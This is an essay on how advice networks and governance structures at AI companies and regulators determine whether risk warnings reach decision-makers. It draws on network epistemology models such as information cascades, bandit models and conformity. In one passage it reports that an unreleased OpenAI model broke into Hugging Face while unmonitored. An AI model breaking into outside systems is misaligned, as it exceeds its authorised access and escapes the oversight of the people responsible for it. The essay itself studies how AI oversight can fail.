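# How Advice Networks Shape Which AI Risks Company Leaders and Regulators Hear About

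## Who advises AI companies and regulators, and four ways a warning can fail

An advice network is the people a decision-maker learns from and the links through which evidence and opinions pass between them. Anyone who runs a large organisation depends on one. The chief executive of an AI company and the official who may have to restrict its new model both learn about dangers from staff, board members, outside experts, official panels and peers. Neither personally checks, for example, whether the model can help an attacker break into a power station's computers.

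This dependence is worrying because advisers who all had the same training may share a blind spot. Some alarming results may also go no further than one busy manager if every result has to pass through that person. Researchers in network epistemology, which draws on economics, philosophy, computer science and several other disciplines, study the general problem. Zollman defines the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* as the study of how the structure of a social network influences the way people acquire, transmit and abandon beliefs.

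### The companies

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published an unusually detailed account of who advises whom. Separate research leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, and all of them report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to a company statement in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies that, but nobody disputes that different senior people are now responsible for different subjects. Constantin concludes that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. If so, Jain might be the first person to see both parts of a danger that spans biology and hacking.

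At OpenAI, test results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and may decide without the group's participation. These rules may change soon, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

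Two boards sit above OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and can appoint and replace all of its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation board can reverse executives' decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can require reports from them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no vote on the company board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions, under an agreement with California's attorney general described by Fortune (2025). When the structure took effect in October 2025, the other seven Foundation directors, including Altman, were to sit on both boards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland also provides oversight for European purposes.

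Outside advice is mostly optional. Under that second framework, OpenAI "may" seek the views of external experts when it assesses a model. It also has standing advisers on narrower matters. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), for example, advises on how its products affect users' mental health. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees OpenAI had just fired, also addresses a Mission Advisory Council as one of the bodies that oversee safety.

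The newest links in these networks are with outside organisations whose staff work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which its staff review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by a team of six, who have access only within an agreed scope and may tell the public what the limits were.

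In September, Altman had matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but argues that it does not meet that promise, and the safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) largely agree. The gap matters because a visiting evaluator with a fixed scope is far less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody thought to look for.

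Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a board elected by its stockholders and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Anthropic designed the Trust to have five members, and the trustees hold no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, they choose their own successors in consultation with the company and advise its board and leadership on AI's risks. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model was safe enough to release. The Trust therefore has an indirect influence on any particular release, because its main power is over who supervises the chief executive.

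### The governments

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and answers to the Commission's leadership. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Office to risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its ministers. It tests advanced models but cannot forbid their release. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce.

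People as well as documents connect these bodies to the companies. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, is a senior technical adviser at CAISI and has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. This is a sensible protection against a conflict of interest, but it also means that less information passes through him between CAISI and OpenAI than an outsider might assume from his two roles.

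### A network of six people

In an invented company of six people, Ada, Bram and Chloe test models, while Dev, Elif and Farid manage the business. Farid decides what to release. Two people have a link if they regularly tell each other what they have learned. Each person could have a link to five others, so counting every pair once gives 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 possible links. The density of the network is the share of those 15 that exist.

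If everyone talks to everyone, the six form a complete network, with all 15 links and a density of 1. Ada's news reaches Farid, or anyone else, in one step. If the six instead sit at a round table in the order above and each talks only to the neighbour on either side, they form a cycle network, with six links and a density of 0.4. News from Ada then takes three steps to reach Dev, who sits opposite.

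Most offices look like neither of these. Suppose the three testers, who studied the same subject and eat lunch together, all talk to one another, and so do the three managers. This tendency of people to connect with others like themselves is called homophily. Chloe, who runs the testing team, also talks to two of the managers, Dev and Farid, but no other tester talks to a manager. She is a broker, a person through whom most of the contact between two groups passes (here, all of it).

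This last network has eight links and a density of about 0.53, so it is denser than the cycle. But if Chloe goes on holiday, the testers cannot reach the managers. In the cycle, any one person could be away and news could still travel the other way round the table. The number of links is a poor guide to whether a warning will get through, because it matters a great deal where the links are.

### Four ways a warning can fail

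Suppose the company's new model refuses to give dangerous instructions at the start of a conversation but gives them late in a very long one, and Farid releases the model anyway. This can happen in four ways.

1. The warning is *not found*: nobody in the network has evidence good enough to show that the danger is real.
2. The warning is *not passed on*: somebody has the evidence, but it does not reach the person who decides, or reaches that person without the part that mattered.
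3. The warning is *discounted*: it arrives intact, but the decision-maker gives it less weight than the evidence deserves and does not believe it.
4. The warning is *overruled*: the decision-maker believes it and goes ahead for other reasons.

Ada, the most junior tester, comes across the flaw. In the first version of the story, she sees a single strange answer at the end of a long session. Bram and Chloe have been running the standard tests, which use short conversations, and they tell her that everything looks clean. She puts the answer down to a glitch and goes back to the standard tests, so nobody turns her clue into a finding. Automatic alarms can fail in a similar way. Constantin reported that when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model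 could do.

In the second version, Ada persists and repeats the long session 40 times. The model gives way in 12 of them. She tells Chloe, whose release date is four days away and who writes "minor issues in extended use" in her summary. Farid reads the summary and learns nothing important. The warning would have failed in the same way if Ada had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

In the next case, Chloe forwards the full result. Farid sees the 12 failures in 40, but because he also knows that Ada is new and that two testers with more experience found nothing, he decides she must have made a mistake. Those testers, Bram and Chloe, never tried long conversations, so their clean results are hardly evidence against Ada's.

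In the last version, Farid accepts Ada's figure and expects some users to find the flaw. But a rival is about to launch a similar product, so he releases the model.

A decision-maker who weighs a warning fairly and rejects it has not discounted it in this sense, even if the warning later turns out to be true, because the standard is the evidence available at the time. Discounting and overruling can also be very hard to tell apart from outside. After an accident, Farid has every reason to claim that he had doubted Ada's result, since an honest mistake sounds better than knowingly taking a risk. Anything he wrote before the release is much better evidence of what he believed than his later account.

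Changing the network helps most when somebody has failed to pass on a warning. A direct link from Ada to Farid, or to a board member, would bypass Chloe, provided that Ada dared to use it. Changing the network helps only partly when nobody has found the flaw. Ada might have kept testing if she had not heard so early that her colleagues' tests were clean, and a tester from elsewhere might have tried long conversations as a matter of course. But no change to the network will reveal a flaw that nobody has the tools to detect. The help is also partial when the recipient discounts a warning. Another link from Ada to Farid would add nothing, because he already has her message, but a second result from someone with no connection to her team might change his mind.

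When Farid overrules a warning he already believes, giving him another source of information won't help. The remedy has to change his incentives, bind him by law, or give somebody else the power to stop him. That other person also depends on the advice network to learn about the warning. At OpenAI, the board can reverse a chief executive who goes against the Safety Advisory Group, but only if it knows what has happened. Under the OpenAI framework, the board's committee gets its reports from the company's leadership, whose decision it would be reviewing. Kolter's right to attend meetings and a policy that lets employees raise concerns provide other routes for information. Still, an executive can overrule a warning that is then not passed on to the board.

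### What would count as evidence

Real accidents that resemble Ada's story are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether advisers who are alike, and researchers who are tightly connected, do worse at noticing risks across many kinds of problem or only under particular conditions. If it is only under particular conditions, such groups may do better under others, and the useful task is to identify those conditions. The general theory gives some reason to expect this second answer. Zollman concludes that there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief, and that we can't say unequivocally whether more connections help without specifying what the group is trying to learn.

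Accidents alone can't show whether having like-minded advisers makes leaders more likely to miss warnings. Investigators might examine 20 missed warnings and find that 18 occurred in companies whose leaders had like-minded advisers. If nine in ten of all companies have such advisers, though, 18 is the number to expect even if the likeness made no difference. The investigators need to compare these cases with companies, panels or teams that faced similar risks with a different pattern of advice, including those that caught the problem in time and so never attracted an inquiry. They also need to count false alarms, because a network that sent Farid every worry would miss very little, but he would soon stop reading what it sent.

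In a simulation, a modeller can change the links between people and hold everything else fixed, but the results depend on how the simulated people learn. Zollman describes two ways to check simulations in the laboratory. Researchers can test the assumption about individuals, such as whether people average their neighbours' opinions, or they can test the prediction about groups by placing volunteers in different networks and seeing which group ends up closer to the truth. A model can predict the group result correctly even if its assumption about individuals is wrong.

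Observations of real institutions are closer than laboratory experiments to what a regulator or a chief executive needs to know, but they are harder to interpret because people choose their advisers. If a panel's members agree, they may have persuaded each other, or the person who appointed them may have picked people who already agreed. The panel would have reached a different view if the same members had been connected differently only if they had persuaded each other.

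## How a well-connected group can settle on the wrong answer

The members of a group can lead each other into a mistake even if they are all honest and reason well. They may copy each other's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. They may share all their evidence, but an early batch that happens to be misleading may persuade everyone to stop collecting more. Or they may act against their own judgement because they want to fit in. Researchers have modelled each of these processes.

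### Copying verdicts

An information cascade occurs when people who act in turn find it sensible to follow those before them and set aside their own information. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the first models in 1992. Zollman explains the idea with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person in a queue privately draws three marbles, then announces a guess about whether the bag holds more red or more blue, and earns a reward for being right. Each person hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see the marbles they were based on.

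Suppose Mina is fourth in the queue. She draws two blues and a red, but the three people ahead of her have all said red. The first person had only their own marbles to go on, so they must have drawn at least two reds. If Mina adds the first person's three marbles to her own, the total is either three red and three blue or four red and two blue, so the first announcement alone makes red the better bet.

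Mina learns much less from the second announcement. A second person with the same draw as hers would have reasoned as she just did and said red, so she can rule out only that this person drew three blues. She learns about as little from the third announcement. She says red, and the people behind her learn very little from it.

Suppose the first person draws two red marbles and one blue, and each of the next nine draws two blue and one red. All ten announce red, even though together they have drawn 19 blue marbles and 11 red.

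Early on, somebody who draws three blues can break a run of reds, but each new announcement of red strengthens the case for red until even three blues can't outweigh it. If everyone knows that two-thirds of the marbles are one colour, and either colour is equally likely, the sixth person will say red after five reds, whatever they draw. From then on the announcements carry no information. If the bag is actually two-thirds blue, the first five people will all say red about 6% of the time, and everyone after them will repeat the wrong answer. Zollman notes that the group will eventually abandon the wrong answer if there is some chance of a person getting evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements. In AI testing, a working demonstration of an attack might be such evidence.

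Experimenters have run this game with paid volunteers. According to Zollman's review, groups mostly failed to use all the information their members held, as the theory predicts, although very long cascades may behave differently. Individuals were less predictable than groups. Some trusted their own draw when, in theory, they should have followed the queue, which helped the people behind them by adding fresh evidence. But volunteers also gave weight to late announcements they should have ignored, which made the cascades worse. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave some volunteers evidence strong enough to justify breaking a cascade, but those volunteers did not always break it. That result is the most troubling for safety testing, because a junior tester who has a strong result and several confident colleagues is in a similar position.

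When team leaders approve a release one after another, later speakers may defer to earlier ones instead of sharing their own evidence. If Bram says the model looks clean and Chloe defers to him despite mild doubts, Farid hears two opinions but receives little more than one person's evidence, and he never learns about Chloe's doubts. The natural response is to circulate the test results so that everyone can see the evidence for themselves.

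### Sharing everything and stopping too soon

A group that shares all its evidence can still settle on the wrong answer, because people also choose what evidence to collect. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of this problem in 1998, and Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* applied it to science in 2007. The model is one of a family called bandit models, after the slang for slot machines. A gambler facing two machines can learn how well each one pays only by playing it.

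Zollman begins with four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each gives a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Once all four have heard both results, even the most hopeful puts the probability that the new treatment is better at only 0.46, so they all choose the old one.

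Nobody then tries the new treatment again. Further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. The chance of two such results is 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had heard only her own result, her confidence in the new treatment would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

The general model has an option A, which everyone knows succeeds half the time, and an option B. In the version in O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017), B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is a small number, and the simulated researchers do not know which. In fact it is 0.5 + ε, so B is better. Each researcher starts with a random belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Every round then has the same steps:

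1. Researchers whose belief is below 0.5 use A, and the others use B.
2. Each researcher who uses B tries it n times and counts k successes.
3. Everyone sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
4. Everyone updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

In Zollman's simulations the rounds continue until everyone has given up on B or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

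Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A belief of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if B is better divided by their probability if B is worse. If B is better, each success has probability 0.5 + ε and each failure 0.5 − ε. If B is worse, the two probabilities swap. A success and a failure therefore cancel out, and only the surplus of successes over failures matters. That surplus is k − (n − k), or 2k − n, so

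likelihood ratio = ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2k − n)

Suppose ε is 0.001 and ten researchers form a complete network. All of them are using B, with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6, and each tries it 1,000 times. If B were better, they would expect about 5,010 successes in the 10,000 trials, but they get 4,940. The surplus is 2 × 4,940 − 10,000 = −120, and (0.501 / 0.499)^(−120) is about 0.62. For the most confident researcher, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.93 and the belief from 0.6 to about 0.48. All ten therefore give up on B, and the group never gets any more data on it.

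None of the researchers has misread the evidence, since 4,940 successes do favour the view that B is worse. But the evidence is weak, because even when B is better, 10,000 trials produce 4,940 successes or fewer about 8% of the time. The researchers have shifted only from mildly in favour of B to mildly against it, but the effect is permanent because they all shifted together.

In a cycle network, the same ten people would each learn the results of only 3,000 trials, their own and their two neighbours'. If the bad luck were spread evenly, each would see 1,482 successes, and a belief of 0.6 would fall only to about 0.565. Everyone who started above roughly 0.54 would keep using B and produce another round of data, probably with better results. In practice the luck would be uneven, so some researchers might see results good enough to raise their belief.

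With ten researchers, 1,000 trials each per round and an ε of 0.001, simulated groups settle on B, the better option, about 89% of the time in a complete network and 97% of the time in a cycle. This gain from sharing results with fewer people is called the Zollman effect. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) shows that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the better option is easier to identify. According to *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025), cutting links is only one way to get the effect.

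Zollman compared a complete network of six people with the most reliable six-person network. After disappointing results from B, about four times as many people changed their choice in the complete network as in the other. When only one person was still using B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. In a sparse network, a run of bad results reaches only one neighbourhood, so people elsewhere continue to test B.

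Good results also spread slowly through sparse networks. In Zollman's simulations, complete networks that found the truth did so in far fewer rounds than cycles did. The gap widened as the groups grew, because complete networks got faster and cycles got slower. Among six-person networks, the five fastest were complete or nearly so, while four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. A small gain in reliability sometimes took much more time. Zollman leaves open whether speed or reliability matters more, since that depends on the problem. Speed might reasonably matter more to a safety team with four days until a release than to a government planning ten years of research.

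The modellers know that real researchers do not apply Bayes' rule perfectly. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) defends this simplification well by arguing that if even perfectly rational agents can stay ignorant, then some ignorance must have a cause other than individual failings. This justifies using the model to identify a possible cause, but it does not show how often that cause operates in real groups.

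### The stomach ulcer example

Zollman's best-known historical example, which he used in 2010, is research on stomach ulcers. In the usual telling, doctors had two rival explanations, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a staining method unsuitable for detecting them. His readers reasonably trusted a large study and dropped the bacterial explanation. They studied acid instead for about three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease.

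The weak point in this story is its timing, because most researchers seem to have given up on bacteria before Palmer published his study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years just before that study. Of 162 papers, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Terms related to acid appeared in 145.

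They could plausibly have given up for other reasons. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed when others tried to reproduce them, an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work, and many doctors blamed stress. Radomski and colleagues searched only one database, and only in English, so they can't rule out active research on bacteria elsewhere, and they don't claim to know exactly when or why the idea declined. But their evidence is much better than the evidence for the usual story, which nobody had checked in this way.

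They also question whether that story was ever plausible, because a widely read study has more readers who might notice its flaws. Two researchers, Freedberg and Barron, had already warned about the staining method, and Palmer cited them. Even if Palmer's study had been decisive, it would have been an imperfect illustration of the bandit model, in which nobody can criticise a method and errors come from bad luck that further trials would correct. Palmer's method could have missed the bacteria however many stomachs he examined.

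Radomski and colleagues argue that a replacement case is hard to find. In such a case, researchers would have pursued the better hypothesis and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. When scientists reject a good idea too early, some of them usually hold out, which causes a controversy. The bandit model therefore describes a way groups could fail, but it lacks a well-documented case of a scientific community failing this way.

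### Acting against one's own belief

Unlike the researchers in the bandit model, who always do what they think best, real people sometimes act against their own judgment. In the 1720s Charles Maitland, a physician, knew that variolation, a deliberate mild infection with smallpox, protected patients from the disease, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of other British doctors. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) suggests that he was conforming to his profession, though it acknowledges that nobody can be sure of his motives.

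They add a desire to conform to a version of the bandit model in which researchers are uncertain about both options and estimate each one's success rate from the results they have seen. If a of a researcher's neighbours used option A in the last round and b of them used option B, then to that researcher

value of A = k × (a − b) + estimated success rate of A

The formula for the value of B is the same, but with a and b swapped. Here k is the strength of the desire to conform, not a number of successes as above. The researcher picks the option with the higher value.

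Suppose a researcher with nine neighbours estimates that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 55%, but seven of her neighbours use A and two use B. If k is 0.1, A is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.50 = 1.00 to her and B is worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.55 = 0.05. She uses A even though she believes B is better, so her colleagues don't see the results she would have produced with B. If k is 0.0005, the values are 0.5025 and 0.5475, and she uses B.

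Weatherall and O'Connor simulated random networks of ten people in which B succeeded 55% of the time and A 50%. The groups settled on B in 96% of runs, both with no desire to conform and with a slight one (k at 0.0005). With k at 0.1, they settled on B in 55% of runs, little better than chance. That is a very strong desire to conform, since a majority of just one neighbour outweighs a 20-point difference in estimated success rates, four times the real difference. The simulations therefore give no reason to worry about a slight desire to conform, but they show that a strong one can make the evidence almost irrelevant. When Weatherall and O'Connor raised k to 0.5 and offered five options, only one of them better than the rest, groups found the best option 19% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88% of the time.

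An outsider would have trouble noticing the problem. With k at 0.1, all ten people did the same thing in 99% of runs, but they all believed in what they were doing in only about 16%. A cascade can look identical from outside, but the people in it have concluded that the others are probably right. A confidential survey could therefore expose conformity, but it would reveal much less about a cascade unless it included questions about people's own evidence.

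The shape of the network matters here for a different reason than in the Zollman effect. With k at 0.1, groups arranged in a ring chose B in 87% of runs. Someone on the border between stretches of A users and B users has one neighbour of each kind, so the two pressures cancel out and that person chooses based on the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor also tested a wheel, which is a ring plus one person linked to everybody, and those groups chose B in only 57% of runs.

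They found another kind of failure in networks made of two tightly knit groups with a single link between them. When the desire to conform was strong enough, one group settled on A and the other on B in a quarter to a half of runs. The person who links the A group to the B group sees good results from B and comes to believe in it, but she keeps using A because all her close colleagues do. Those colleagues see only her own results, none of which involve B. Chloe has a similar position between testers and managers in the six-person company, and learning the truth would do little for her own side if she were unwilling to be the first to act on it.

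Conformity did less harm in the simulations when B's advantage was larger. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that it also matters who is harmed by a mistake. Doctors in the 1840s who refused to wash their hands, for example, did not themselves die of the infections they spread. They also cite an experiment in which people conformed less when the task was important and a correct answer earned them money. On hard tasks, the same conditions made people conform more, presumably because they were unsure and relied on their peers. Both findings give reason to worry about conformity at AI companies, where judging a new model's risks is often hard and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on outsiders.

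Conformity can produce more than one of the four failures. If Bram suspects that long conversations are dangerous but keeps running the standard tests because everybody else does, nobody finds the warning. If Farid believes Ada's result but releases the model because every other company is releasing a similar one, he overrules the warning.

### Applying the bandit model to AI risk

In an AI version of the bandit model, ten safety teams can spend their money on a familiar line of research or on an unfamiliar one, such as what goes wrong in very long conversations. A few try the unfamiliar line, their first results are dull, and everyone hears about them. No one funds the work again, so if the danger is real, nobody finds it. The opposite error doesn't last in this model, because teams that study an imaginary danger keep producing evidence against it. The model might therefore help to explain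 neglected risks, but it can't explain false alarms that persist.

The translation needs at least seven premises, and some are shakier than others.

1. Only teams that work on the neglected question produce evidence about it. As Zollman points out, people can escape the trap if evidence arrives whatever they choose to do. Users of a released model will have long conversations with it and may report the failures, with no help from a funder. The premise is more plausible for dangers that ordinary use rarely reveals.

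2. The familiar research reveals nothing about the neglected question. This is doubtful too, because testers stumble on things, as Ada did. Zollman reports similar conclusions from a model without this premise, though, so some overlap between the two lines of research might not remove the problem.

3. The answer stays the same while people look for it. Option B's success rate never changes, but developers keep replacing their AI models, and a dull result from last year's model may not apply to this year's. A team that understands this has a reason to look again, which the simulated researchers never have.

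4. Everyone can recognise a success and reads the results in the same way. A team that looks for a danger and finds nothing may have shown that the danger is small, or only that its test was poor. People with different theories may also need to share more than their findings. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or takes up oxygen. Some agents observed gas and others observed weight. When they shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the two groups favoured different theories. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both came to favour oxygen. In the marble game, by contrast, people share their verdicts and what they lack is each other's evidence.

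5. The teams start with independent and widely scattered beliefs. If ten starting beliefs are random, the chance that all ten fall below 0.5, so that nobody ever tries B, is 1 in 1,024. Teams whose members had the same training might all start at 0.3. They would never try the neglected line even once, and it would make no difference who talked to whom.

6. Each team backs whatever currently looks best, and what is best for the team is best for everyone. A company's team may drop a promising search for dangers because a discovery would delay a product. A public funder may do the opposite and support an unpopular line precisely because nobody else will. The model includes neither motive.

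7. The difference between the options is small compared with the noise in the results. A large danger that is easy to demonstrate would show up in a few trials, and a well-connected group would learn about it quickly. The premise fits subtle or rare dangers better.

The fifth premise matters most for working out why a line of research has no funding. Unlucky results may have been widely shared, every funder may have thought the work unpromising from the start, or it may have threatened somebody's profits. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know who first tried the work, what they found, who heard about it, and when each team stopped. The dates are especially important because they undermined the story about ulcers.

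## When fewer connections help, and when they only slow learning

In the best-known simulations of the Zollman effect, option B succeeds only slightly more often than option A, 50.1% of the time compared with 50%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested whether the effect holds for other values (*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More*). They varied B's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials each researcher runs per round from one to several thousand, and the group size from 4 to 100. For each setting, they ran at least 10,000 simulations and compared a complete network with a cycle.

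### How fast the effect fades

With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each, the cycle's eight-point advantage shrinks to under two points when B succeeds 51% of the time, and disappears when B succeeds 52.5% of the time or more.

This is because misleading results become rarer as B's advantage grows. Suppose all ten researchers use B for one round and pool their 10,000 trials. If B's true success rate is 50.1%, the pooled success rate will fall below 50%, and so count against B, about 42% of the time. At 51% this happens about 2% of the time, and at 52.5% less than once in a million rounds. A sparse network helps by keeping misleading results from spreading, so it helps little when they are rare.

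With B at 51%, the gap between the two networks widened as the number of trials per round fell. Researchers who get small batches of data revise their beliefs more often, based on short runs that are more likely to mislead.

Large groups also gain little from sparse connections. With 100 researchers and B back at 50.1%, the complete network settled on B in 99.12% of runs and the cycle did so in 100%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. If each round lasted a week, the complete network would take about five months and the cycle about 38 years.

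Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the reliability of large groups to the amount of data they pool. A rough calculation suggests that optimists matter too. In a complete network everyone has the same evidence, so the group abandons B only if the evidence gets bad enough to push its most hopeful member below 0.5. If that person's initial belief in B is m, the likelihood ratio has to fall to (1 − m)/m. By a standard theorem, the chance that it ever falls so far when B really is better is at most (1 − m)/m. Averaging this limit over the random starting beliefs of N people gives

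chance of wrongly abandoning B ≈ 1 / (N − 1)

That is about 11% for ten people and 1% for 100, close to the failure rates in the simulations. The highest of ten random beliefs averages 0.91, and the highest of 100 averages 0.99, so a large group nearly always includes somebody who is very hard to discourage. If all 100 people started at 0.6 instead, the theorem's upper limit on their failure rate would be 67%. The actual rate would be lower, because 100 people produce a lot of data in one round, but the group would lose much of the protection that comes with its size.

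### Models in which more connections win

The complete network did not clearly beat the cycle in any of these settings, but it does in some models that make different assumptions about the people in the network.

In a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), people sometimes try the option they think is worse. One option always pays nothing, while the other pays 1 on average but varies so much that it often looks bad. Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with groups of eight. When people tried the option they thought was worse only 5% of the time, groups connected in a cycle, where each person sees the results of two neighbours, earned more than groups where everyone sees everyone's results. At 35%, the fully connected groups earned more. People who keep exploring can't get permanently stuck on the worse option, so they presumably lose more than they gain by seeing fewer results. Both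 advantages shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

Holman and Bruner (2015) added biased agents who try to win the others over to their own view, whatever the truth. Well-connected groups did better here too, probably because more connections dilute the biased agents' influence. If one of a researcher's two neighbours is biased, a third of the results she sees, counting her own, come from that neighbour. If she has nine neighbours and only one is biased, the share is a tenth. This result may be more relevant than Zollman's to a regulator who learns about an AI model mainly from the company selling it.

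The advice to share less is also odd, because the Zollman effect is strongest when good data are scarce, which is when withholding data seems hardest to justify. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as researchers who are more stubborn or more inclined to explore, or a rule about how much evidence a group needs before it drops an option. These keep the testing going and still let everyone see every result.

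### Experiments with people

Psychologists have put volunteers into networks and compared how well they solve problems. These experiments test the broader idea behind the bandit model, that a group can share too much too early. They don't match the model exactly, since the volunteers usually choose among many solutions instead of two.

In the experiments reported in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), volunteers guessed numbers, received scores, and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with more long-range links did best on problems that needed little exploration, while networks made of local cliques had the advantage on problems that rewarded broad exploration. Goldstone explained in a press release on Newswise that different cliques could pursue different answers, so the group searched more widely. In another of the experiments,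 people in a group converged on similar solutions even when a different one was equally good.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite. They ran 256 web-based games in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape with several peaks. In each of 15 rounds, every player picked a point on a map and learned its payoff, along with the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The groups used eight different networks, some of which let information reach everyone in fewer steps than others. Groups in the faster networks earned more, even though this kind of landscape was supposed to favour slower ones.

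Every player had three neighbours in all eight networks, so the experiment compared different arrangements of the same number of links. That makes it a weak test of whether people should have fewer contacts. The 256 games also provide less evidence than their number might suggest, because they used only eight networks. A later analysis of 232 of these games found that payoffs fell by 4.65 points for each extra step in the average distance between players. That trend was statistically significant when each game counted as a separate observation, but not when each network did (p = 0.08).

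*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) provides the clearest case for partial isolation. Volunteers tried to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients three at a time, with 72 attempts each. There were 144 of them, all students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which led to better remedies and further ingredients. There were two such lines of discovery, and the best remedies needed ingredients from far along both.

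The students worked in groups of six. In 12 groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and students saw only their partner's work. From halfway through, a student occasionally moved from one pair to another. Seven of these partly connected groups developed both lines of remedies far enough to combine them, compared with none of the fully connected groups. The experiment is small, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

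The fully connected groups did better at first. When one student discovered a useful ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, and the whole group followed the same line. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts. But isolation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same line. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but after the first contact everyone switched to whichever line was ahead.

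Derex and Boyd think their result differs from Mason and Watts's because the tasks differ. On a map, a player stuck on a low peak can jump anywhere in one move. In the virus task, a group that has spent 35 attempts on one line would have to start the other from the beginning and score poorly for some time. Converging early could therefore hurt groups more in the virus task.

### The way people copy

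The effect of a network's shape also depends on how people use what they see. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated groups of 100 people searching for good solutions over 200 steps, in ten networks. In some runs, each person looked at three contacts and considered copying the one with the highest payoff. In others, each person considered copying the most common solution among the three. In both cases, people switched only if the new solution was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change by themselves.

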